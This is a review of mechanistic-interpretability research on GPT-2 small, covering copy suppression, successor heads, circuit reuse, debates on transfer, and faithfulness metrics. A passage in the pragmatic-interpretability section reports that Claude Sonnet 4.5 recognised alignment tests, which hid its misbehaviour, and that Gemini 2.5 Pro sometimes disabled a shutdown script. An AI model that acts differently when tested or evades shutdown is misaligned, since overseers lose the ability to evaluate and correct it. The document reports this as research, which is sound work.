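In the IOI task, head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary", the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied what the head does outside this task, using OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web text that GPT-2 learned from. They found that the same behaviour lowers the model's loss on average.

Their example is "All's fair in love and". The layers before layer 10 predict "love" again, so the residual stream at "and" contains the vector the model uses to score "love". Head 10.7 computes its query from this residual stream and attends to the earlier "love". It then writes a vector that lowers the score of "love", which raises the probability of "war". In an IOI sentence, the name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers its score in the same way, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

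McDougall and colleagues first tested this on the head's weights. They simulated the head attending to each token in the vocabulary and found that for 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They then tested where the head attends by using the vector that scores a token as the query and comparing it with every token's key. In 95.7% of cases, the best match was the same token. GPT-2 small uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them, so the head might just have been matching similar vectors. To check this, they repeated the test with a query built from the token's input representation, and the match was much weaker.

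To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else the head does. At each position they kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and replaced the head's output from all the others with averages. From what remained they kept only the part that lowers the score of the token being attended to. They then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

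effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the reduced head) / (divergence with the head's direct output averaged away)

On OpenWebText this came to 76.9%, and to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most. No one had selected the text to suit the hypothesis, so this is a harder test than any that Wang and colleagues or Hanna and colleagues ran.

The paper's appendices make the 76.9% less impressive. The same procedure recovered more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, including heads that nobody thinks are copy suppressors. The result also depends on the measure. The reduced head preserved 82% of the head's net benefit to the model's loss, but only 45% when the researchers counted the size of every change in loss, helpful or harmful. The paper's explanation is weakest on the head's attention. When the researchers recomputed attention using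 only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, they recovered 25% of the effect. They reached 61% after allowing for related word forms, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitting a correction for every token. They acknowledge that they can't say exactly when the head suppresses a token, or by how much.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that such heads help the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this, since head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence while most heads increase it. But this could be a side effect, and the head may have formed to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. McDougall and colleagues suggested looking for evidence of this in models saved at different points in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does something similar with models of 160 million parameters. In a task with a repeated name, a harmful copying effect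 appears at training step 1,800 and a helpful suppressing effect at step 6,000. This order fits the idea that suppression forms to correct copying, but the suppressing heads in that study help with the name task, whereas 10.7 suppresses the right name, so the mechanism may differ.

The copy-suppression account also changes the interpretation of other findings about head 10.7. Some researchers had credited the head with favouring known facts over false statements in a prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) argues that such heads may suppress copying in general, in which case they would suppress true statements too. McDougall and colleagues had already found that 10.7 lowers the scores of repeated tokens in random sequences, which contain no facts. They also estimate that copy suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair that follows when the name movers are removed.

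They found heads with similar signatures in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia family of open models, but did not work out the mechanism there. Heads that look similar may work differently. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes visually similar copy suppression in a toy model, but the suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head, so it cannot respond to that head's output the way head 10.7 responds to the name movers.

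### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for one type of attention head in many models. When a successor head attends to "Monday", it raises the score of "Tuesday". It does the same for numbers, months and other ordered lists.

Their test uses only the model's weights. Like the copying test for the name movers, it simulates a head that attends to a single token. The head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. It qualifies as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half the tokens across eight lists: numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. Numbers make up about two-thirds of the tokens, so a head could qualify on numbers alone.

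Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, a much wider range than for any of the circuits above. Some models lack them, including GPT-2 Large, which has the same design as GPT-2 small.

They then studied head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B in detail. A sparse autoencoder trained on the first MLP's outputs found features that track a number's last digit. One is active on "2", "32" and "172", and also on "February" and "second". When the researchers fed only this feature to the head, it raised the scores of numbers ending in 3. They also subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the feature for 7, and the head raised the score of "eighth". Edits that raised the digit worked 89% of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% of the time for months. Edits that lowered it mostly failed, because the head gives later items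 in a list higher scores than earlier ones, and the last-digit features don't capture this bias. Editing also failed for days and letters, so the features don't explain the step from "Monday" to "Tuesday", the standard example of what a successor head does.

Gould and colleagues also ran the head on passages from The Pile, a large collection of text used to train Pythia. Succession accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in the model's loss, and other behaviours, including completing acronyms, accounted for the rest. On each of 64 prompts that continued a numbered list, this head did more than any other to raise the right answer. These results cover only one head in one model. Across models, the evidence is mainly that some head has the right weights, and *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that the best candidates in different 1B models attend to different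 tokens.

### How the three results compare

| | Greater-than | Copy suppression | Successor heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is explained | one task | one head | one type of head |
| Models | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small, with partial checks elsewhere | 31 million to 12 billion parameters |
| Tested on | one template and a few related prompts | ordinary web text | eight ordered lists; ordinary text in one model |
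| Main result | about 89% of the model's score | 76.9% of the head's effect on output probabilities | next item correct for more than half the tokens |
| Least understood | how the MLPs compare years | when and how strongly the head attends | days and letters |

The percentages measure different things, so greater-than's 89% does not mean it is the best understood of the three. Hanna and colleagues explain a behaviour from the start year to the prediction, but only for sentences of a particular form. McDougall and colleagues cover all kinds of text, but only for one of 144 heads, and they take the earlier layers' predictions as given. Gould and colleagues cover many models, but their mechanism is so short that it can be read largely from the weights. Each group covered more in one respect by covering less in another, and none explained a whole behaviour on ordinary text, even in GPT-2 small.

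### Components shared between tasks

If a model used a separate circuit for every task, a catalogue of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the IOI circuit is also used for other tasks. They compared it with the circuit for a coloured-objects task, in which the prompt lists, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must name the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small does badly at this task, so they used GPT-2 medium and began by finding a version of the IOI circuit in it.

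Both circuits begin with duplicate token and induction heads and end with mover heads, but the heads in between differ. The IOI circuit has inhibition heads (Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads), which steer the movers away from a wrong answer, while the coloured-objects circuit has "content gatherer" heads, which steer them towards the right one. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three colours at random.

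When the most important 2% of heads at each stage were counted, the IOI and coloured-objects circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover were only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the coloured-objects circuit. The paper also traced a greater-than circuit in the same model, which had 18 components and shared only three with the IOI circuit. It states that the greater-than and IOI circuits in GPT-2 small have essentially no heads in common, but the published lists for both circuits include induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

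An overlap of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect between unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses an automated method and finds component overlaps of 62% to 100% between any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models. The circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. At the level of neurons, almost no pair of tasks overlapped by more than 19%. Some of the component overlap may come from the MLPs, since *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) reports that every MLP appeared in every circuit it examined. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads for their 78%, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, two tasks can use the same component for different things.

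Merullo and colleagues' intervention is better evidence of reuse. GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the coloured-objects questions correctly, and its errors were always one of the other two colours in the list. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new errors.

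The researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so this does not mean that the model could have reached 93.7% unaided. Redirecting the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Redirecting the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and this result is more informative because they worked mainly by changing other heads. The movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the IOI circuit. The connection between inhibition heads and movers therefore works on colours as well as names, even though the model does not make good use of it.

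*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) accepts this as evidence that reuse can occur but warns against assuming it in other settings. Merullo and colleagues' own preliminary results support that caution. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers in the coloured-objects task, but were no longer among the most important. Two tasks in a larger model may therefore rely on different heads of the same kinds.

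## Three views on what small real-text models can teach

Researchers have partly explained a few narrow behaviours in GPT-2 small, but they disagree about how much these explanations help us understand frontier models. Some see the small model as a bridge, because what they find by studying it closely will probably appear in large models too. Critics say the circuits are as brittle as results from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, because in both cases researchers picked tasks that would yield neat explanations. A more pragmatic group would work on large models now and keep whichever methods prove useful there.

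### Circuits, phenomena and methods

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "transfer" for three different things.

A particular circuit might transfer, meaning that another model would complete the sentence about Mary and John with its own duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads, connected in the same order. Researchers would have to match the heads by role, since the label "9.6" doesn't identify the equivalent head in a model with a different number of layers and heads.

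A general phenomenon might transfer to larger models even if the circuit does not. The IOI study offers several candidates, including pointers, backup heads, heads that work against the right answer, and induction heads reused for a new purpose. A large model might contain all of these and still solve the name task with a very different circuit from the published one.

Methods might transfer too. A technique such as path patching will run on a larger model, but that is useful only if its results are still correct there. Knowing how a method fails is also useful. An early version of the IOI work used ablation averages taken from ordinary IOI sentences, which preserved the repetition and made the duplicate token and induction heads look unimportant. The same mistake is possible with other tasks and with models of any size, so anyone who uses averages for ablation can learn from it.

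### The bridge

Wang and colleagues took their argument from biology, where research on a model organism such as the fruit fly leads to discoveries that hold for other species. Their premises were that studying a clearly defined task in a single model allows a much richer description than a broad survey would, and that the phenomena in that description "are likely to be found in broader circumstances".

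Their experience supports the premise about detail. They found the backup heads only because they removed the name movers to check that they hadn't missed any copies, and were surprised that the circuit still worked. A quick survey of twenty tasks would probably not have included that check.

The argument depends more on the premise about broader circumstances, which has less support. Fruit flies are informative about people partly because the two species share ancestors and therefore many genes. GPT-2 small is not an ancestor of today's models in that sense, though it shares their general design, their training objective and their training on human text. Those similarities may be enough to make it informative about today's models, but the analogy with fruit flies cannot establish that.

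A toy model does little besides the behaviour being studied, so a complete explanation is within reach. A real language model has many other behaviours that get in the way. The IOI team also preferred a real model for this reason, since researchers who have dealt with those complications can be a little more confident that their findings will apply to larger, more capable models.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 framework for transformer circuits and gave the IOI team feedback on their paper, made the case at greater length soon after the paper appeared. He ultimately wanted to reverse-engineer frontier models, and he saw studying circuits "in the wild" as the next step up from toy models. By his count there were perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models, and he wanted at least twenty. He also asked why anyone should care about a cherry-picked task in a tiny model. One answer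 was that researchers had learned general principles from IOI, such as redundancy and the reuse of existing parts for new purposes. Another was that they had been forced to refine activation patching into more precise tools.

He also thought researchers could use well-understood circuits to test other methods. Probing, for example, trains a simple classifier to read some property off a model's activations. It scales easily to large models but reveals little about the mechanism. If researchers try it on a circuit they already understand, they can see what it misses. I expect this argument to hold up longer than the biological one, because it works even if no large model contains anything like the IOI circuit. However, it requires a reliable account of the circuit, and the IOI circuit failed its hardest completeness tests.

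Nanda also defended studying even smaller models, called toy language models. These are transformers with one to four layers that learn from ordinary text and code, just as large models do. Less can happen between their input and output, so they are much easier to interpret. He hoped to find basic circuits in them that recur in models of every size. He also hoped researchers would learn from them how to reverse-engineer networks in general, though he was less sure of this because some techniques that worked well in toy models seemed to generalise poorly by comparison. His best example of a recurring circuit was the induction head. Elhage and colleagues had worked out its mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs, and Nanda reported finding such heads in every model he had looked at.

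Induction heads, the best-known case of transfer, were first found in a model far smaller than GPT-2 small. This weakens the case that GPT-2 small is a necessary step, and suggests that learning from real text may matter more than having twelve layers. However, the IOI study showed induction heads being used in a way that work on two-layer models had given no reason to expect.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by an OpenAI interpretability researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. The essay also argues that future AI systems may differ greatly from current ones, and that someone who knows why a safety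 method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. On this view, small models are steps toward larger ones, and building an interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

The essay measures progress against the IOI circuit, which has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and leaves out the MLPs. The OpenAI group says it can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over the whole training text, which is a slightly harder test than using averages over one task. But the group gets these results by training new models from scratch to have sparse connections. GPT-2 small was supposed to be a good model organism because nobody had built it to be understood, and the group has given up that advantage.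 The essay's author guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models.

A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could understand a large model completely, because it absorbs so much of the world's detail. The commenter had once hoped to at least get far more reliable answers than rougher methods give, but had become less optimistic because self-repair and attention heads that work against the answer make this hard in practice. The IOI study is famous partly for these two phenomena.

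### The brittleness objection

The IOI team made much of the criticism of its own work. They called it "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under the lamp because that is where the light is. They had chosen the name task largely because it was crisp and algorithmic, and an algorithm's discrete steps are more likely to leave discrete components that a researcher can find. They suspected that most of what language models do consists instead of huge numbers of small associations spread over many components. If so, success on IOI is weak evidence that researchers would succeed on a behaviour picked at random, and even weaker evidence that they would succeed on one picked because it is dangerous.

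Nanda's advice to newcomers shows how strictly tasks were selected. He recommended tasks that resemble an algorithm, have a one-token answer, offer one natural wrong answer to compare with the right one, and come up often in the training text. This is sensible advice for beginners, and he added that the field really wanted less cherry-picked problems. However, these criteria exclude most of what worries safety researchers. A model that deceives its user does so over many sentences, with no single wrong token to compare with the right one. The criteria that make a task in GPT-2 small tractable also make it resemble a toy task such as modular addition, which meets the first two perfectly.

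Differences between prompts add to the problem. The IOI researchers thought it likely that each of their fifteen templates used a slightly different circuit, and that they had found the one most active across all of them. The logit difference varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 40%, and they could not explain this variation well. A description of the model's average behavior may therefore fit few individual sentences well.

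Critics also complain that the work has no practical use. According to Wang and colleagues, the survey by Räuker and others (2022) argued that one way to evaluate what interpretability has taught us is to use it. Wang and colleagues accepted this test, but the only use they offered was their set of misleading sentences, which did not require the circuit. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) complains more bluntly that most mechanistic interpretability wasn't aimed at being useful. Two years later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed problems that the field must solve before it can deliver many of its practical benefits, which weakens the defence that the science is young and its uses lie ahead. Its co-authors include Nanda, Arthur Conmy of the IOI team and Stephen Casper of MIT, one of the best-known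 critics on this point.

Another worry is that small models can be explained only because they are small. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that people cannot explain how they reach their own decisions, and doubts that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation a person can grasp. If this is right, practice on GPT-2 small trains researchers for a task that is impossible on larger models. The argument is strong against complete explanations but much weaker against partial ones, which can still be useful, just as a doctor can find a tumour without describing the patient molecule by molecule.

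Even a phenomenon that recurs everywhere may be poorly understood. In December 2023 Nanda debated the value of mechanistic interpretability with two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the organisation behind the IOI study (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*). The sceptics denied that models contain induction heads, if the term means heads whose behaviour is well explained by induction. They estimated that replacing such heads with a short program that performs only strict induction would recover just 10–20% of what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. Nanda replied that he had never thought the heads performed only strict induction, and that models seemed to contain many variants of it. He thought the heads' existence showed that networks are not an incomprehensible mess. The sceptics agreed that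 there was more structure than in a random network, but they wanted a much higher standard than that.

### The case for working on large models

How much higher? In the same dialogue Greenblatt proposed about 99%, and his reasoning applies with particular force to GPT-2 small. The usual way to score an explanation of a whole model is to replace the model's components with whatever the explanation says they do, and to see how much of the model's performance survives. With loss as the average error in predicting text, the score is

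(loss after ablation − loss using the explanation) / (loss after ablation − loss of the intact model)

Most of what makes text predictable is fairly basic, such as grammar and common phrases, and GPT-2 small already handles much of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the ablated model has a loss of 10, GPT-2 small has a loss of 3 and GPT-4 has a loss of 2. GPT-2 small would then score (10 − 3)/(10 − 2), or 87.5%, as an "explanation" of GPT-4. A real explanation with the same score might cover nothing that GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 small cannot. Any dangerous abilities would presumably be in the remaining 12.5%. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation scoring below 98% would perform no better than GPT-3.5, the previous model, though he said he ought to double-check this.

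Nanda found this argument compelling but did not accept its conclusion. He thought the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came from a few crucial places where the larger model gets something right, which researchers might be able to study directly. He also doubted that 99% could be reached, because he expected models to be mostly dull heuristics that interact in complicated ways. His best example of a component explained on ordinary text was the copy-suppression head, 10.7. The sceptics replied that the more specific version of that explanation recovered only 30–40% and that they wanted "many nines of reliability".

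Greenblatt did suggest how work on small models could answer him. He would be very impressed if someone could explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium so well that the model still performed as well as GPT-2 small when every component was replaced by its explanation. The explanations would then have to contain something that GPT-2 medium has learned and GPT-2 small hasn't. None of the circuits described so far comes near this, because each covers one task or one head.

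In the comments on the dialogue, John Wentworth proposed the more modest aim of finding a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of a model's behaviour. This would let researchers rule things out long before they had a full explanation. Rohin Shah answered that people who look for circuits are already trying to do this, but that a circuit small enough to be interesting doesn't reach 99% even on a single behaviour.

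Two years later, Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed with the progress it and others had made, and it listed self-repair among the reasons, because causal experiments are hard to interpret when a model compensates for damage. AI had also changed, with frontier models now showing behaviours, such as recognising that they were being tested, that safety researchers had previously discussed mostly in theory.

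The team's central premise is that researchers easily fool themselves. It therefore proposes starting from a goal that matters for safety and checking progress on a "proxy task", an objective test of whether the work is getting closer to that goal. The team drew this lesson from its own research on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured success by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, but could not say how useful a lower error was. It learned much more when it tried the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

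Its main example comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, and the researchers didn't need to find a circuit. In another case, the team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and stated the priority clearly in the prompt. The model then always complied.

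The team explicitly excludes GPT-2 small from its list of settings where open-ended exploration is likely to be productive. It argues that such models are so unlike frontier systems that a researcher can easily end up "studying weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that good projects on them are possible but holds them to a higher standard. It also says that research on models far from future systems contributes to safety mostly by providing evidence about methods. This is close to Nanda's earlier argument for a testing ground, but the team adds that a method should beat simple alternatives such as asking the model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Chris Potts similarly favours methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, though he grants that this could narrow the field.

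The Sonnet example also shows a weakness in judging methods by results alone. The subtracted direction might have contained something besides awareness of being tested, and removing it might have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. The DeepMind team raises this possibility and thinks it unlikely. But ruling it out would require knowing what the direction does inside the model, which is the kind of question circuit research was meant to answer.

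Other critics object to the incentives. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody could have planned the discoveries of Newton or Darwin by working backwards from their uses. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it, but believes that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods must now compete with methods that ignore the model's internals and cost less to run, so work survives if it scores best on the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a fair description of a risk, but it is less persuasive as a defence of GPT-2 small, because a project there can also optimise a metric, such as faithfulness, without producing much understanding.

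### Changes of mind

Some of the researchers who did early circuit work on GPT-2 small now prefer to work on other things. Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote the 2022 IOI paper, which presented its result as evidence that people could come to understand large models mechanistically. Soon afterwards the team said it now considered causal scrubbing, a stricter test, a more robust way to validate a circuit than the paper's three criteria. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

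By 1 December 2023 Shlegeris was arguing the sceptical side against Nanda. One of the two sceptics added that, by his standard, interpretability had never succeeded on a model trained on a real task, which would include the work on IOI. They questioned how much such results explain and how useful they are, but did not claim that the 26 heads identified for IOI were the wrong ones. Greenblatt still thought the field deserved some resources. When the DeepMind team explained its new approach in December 2025, it named Shlegeris, Steinhardt and Casper among those who had argued for something similar earlier.

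Nanda was not an IOI author, but his change of mind is the best documented. In February 2023 he said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the field's core question was whether researchers could understand a single trained model, even if this took a lot of time and effort. In an interview recorded in July 2025, he considered the most ambitious version of that vision "probably dead", according to Robert Wiblin's summary. In his 1 December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presented the Sonnet work as a case where simple steering beat more complex methods.

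These judgements deserve some weight because they come from well-informed people, several of whom had reasons to want the earlier programme to succeed. But they are mainly about where an extra year of research will do the most good. Someone can stop working on GPT-2 small and still believe that what others found there is true of larger models.

### Where the views part

The disagreement about GPT-2 small comes down to five points on which evidence can help.

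1. Measurement. If a circuit's score changes greatly with the choice of ablation or metric, the circuit is a poor answer key for testing other methods. Supporters of the bridge need at least the main heads and their roles to survive such changes.

2. Prompts. Critics expect an explanation built on templates to fail when the wording changes. Supporters can afford some failures, but if a new sentence pattern usually needs a new circuit, the original study described its templates more than it described the model.

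3. Self-repair. Supporters count this as a discovery, and the DeepMind team counts it as an obstacle. Both may be right. What matters is whether researchers can predict the compensation well enough to correct for it, or whether it makes every ablation ambiguous.

4. Recurrence in larger models. The biological analogy needs the phenomena to recur, and the case is stronger still if the circuits do. If neither recurs, GPT-2 small might remain useful for testing methods, provided that success there predicts success elsewhere.

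5. Advantage over toys. Suppose that redundancy, suppression and the rest also appear in networks trained on artificial puzzles, where researchers can check an explanation exhaustively. There would then be little reason to put up with the mess of a real language model. Supporters need examples of something that GPT-2 small taught and a toy could not have.

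## How far the result depends on the way it is measured

When Wang and colleagues ran their 26 heads alone, the circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. This figure depends on what they switched off, what they replaced it with, at which words they did this, and how they averaged the results. Other reasonable choices give very different figures. The difference matters less if each choice leads to the same heads with the same roles, but if those change too, the circuit is partly a product of the experiment.

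### One circuit, many scores

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders varied these decisions one by one in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They first pointed out that Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, such as the one from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9, but tested it by switching off whole heads. In that test, called node ablation, any two heads that stay on can still pass information between them, even by routes that the diagram leaves out. Edge ablation blocks those routes by giving each head normal input only from the earlier components that the diagram connects to it, and replacement values from all the others.

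One might expect the stricter test to lower the score. Instead, the median rose to well over 100%, which means that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because edge ablation at the specified token positions is the version that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. The other choices moved the score as well:

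| Decision | Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | edges instead of whole heads | substantially higher |
| Replacement value | resample instead of mean | lower (statistically significant only for whole heads) |
| Token positions | every position instead of those the circuit specifies | lower |
| Reference set for the mean | more three-name sentences | higher |
| Order of names | repeated name first | higher |
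| Averaging | average the percentages instead of taking a percentage of the averages | substantially higher |

The last row matters because averaging the logit differences before computing a percentage, as Wang and colleagues did, lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we compute a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues' circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores on single sentences had an interquartile range of up to 50%, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

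Results for circuits other than IOI also depend on the way they are measured. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They also retested a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resample ablation its accuracy was 0%, worse than guessing, because the inserted activations came from athletes in other sports and pushed the model towards a wrong answer. They noted that the circuit had been proposed only to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the result doesn't refute the original work.

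### Finding circuits automatically

With automated methods, an algorithm chooses the components instead of the researcher. Every head and MLP in GPT-2 small can send its output to all the later ones, which makes about 32,500 edges if a head's query, key and value count as separate destinations. These methods aim to find the few edges that matter for a task.

Conmy and others introduced ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) in 2023. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, one edge at a time:

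1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted sentence, such as the one about Alice, Bob and Charlie.
2. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the intact model, usually by KL divergence.
3. Remove the edge permanently if the increase is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise put it back.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The method is slow because every edge needs its own run of the model.

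Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together. It runs the model on the original and corrupted sentences, and computes the gradient of an output measure *L*, which is the rate at which *L* would respond to a small change in each component's input. For the edge from component *u* to component *v*,

estimated effect = (output of *u* on the corrupted sentence − output of *u* on the original) · (gradient of *L* with respect to the input of *v*)

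This assumes that the response is linear, which it often isn't. A name mover may already put nearly all its attention on "Mary". A tiny change to its query then has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the whole query would move the attention elsewhere.

EAP-IG reduces this error with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the corrupted and original inputs. Suppose the output equals *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything larger, and the patch moves *x* from 2 to 0. The output falls by 1, but EAP predicts no change because the slope at *x* = 2 is zero. The average slope between 2 and 0 is one half, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the correct answer, −1.

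A better ranking of components still doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how Pythia-70M processes grammatically misleading sentences. They applied the integrated-gradients estimate to sparse autoencoder features and kept those whose estimated effect passed a threshold. Their two circuits scored 0.20 and 3.48, where 1 means a perfect match with the model. Getting close to 1 would have required many hundreds of features, so they interpreted the strongest ones and did not claim to have the full mechanism.

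Automated circuit discovery also depends on the choice of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that researchers know the right circuit in advance. One Tracr model computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its edges supplies only the tokens' positions, which don't vary between inputs. The edge seems necessary under zero ablation, which removes the positions, but useless under resample ablation, which replaces them with identical ones. Conmy and his co-authors had tested ACDC and two other algorithms, all based on resample ablation, against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit to suit resample ablation and adapted the other two algorithms to work on edges. All three then recovered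 the circuit perfectly.

For IOI, "the circuit for the task" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies the ablation method. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, but with mean ablation over three-name sentences it does not.

### Comparing circuits with chance

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing what a random part of the network would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran a set of statistical tests on six circuits. Two were Tracr circuits, and the others were the IOI circuit, a simplified version of the greater-than circuit, an induction circuit from a two-layer transformer, and a circuit from a four-layer transformer that fills in argument names in Python documentation (docstrings).

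Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit. Equivalence requires that the circuit outscore the full model on about half of inputs (40–60%). Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains have no statistical relation to the full model's scores. Minimality requires that removing any edge of the circuit do more damage than removing an irrelevant edge usually does. The researchers measured the damage from removing an irrelevant edge by adding random paths to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges.

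| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | unclear | fail | fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text counts it as a pass, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges made a significant difference.

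The two circuits from GPT-2 small did worst, but the comparison is a little unfair. The Tracr circuits match their models by construction. The IOI circuit came closer to equivalence than any other discovered circuit, beating the full model on 24% of inputs compared with 3–10% for the rest. In the independence test, the measured dependence was 0.001 for both the IOI circuit, which failed, and the induction circuit, which passed. The scales may not be comparable between tasks, but a pass could mean only that the test was too weak to detect dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

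The IOI circuit did better on the more lenient tests. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and removing it did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness, as could about 50% of the greater-than circuit's.

Removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when resample ablation was used, but not when zero ablation was used. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

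### Patching a direction the model does not use

Activation patching can also mislead when it works as intended. Researchers sometimes patch a single direction in a component's activations because they expect the model to store a variable there, such as the position of the repeated name. If *p* is the original activation's projection onto a direction **v**, and *p*′ is that of the inserted activation, the patch adds (*p*′ − *p*)**v** and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that is normally inactive.

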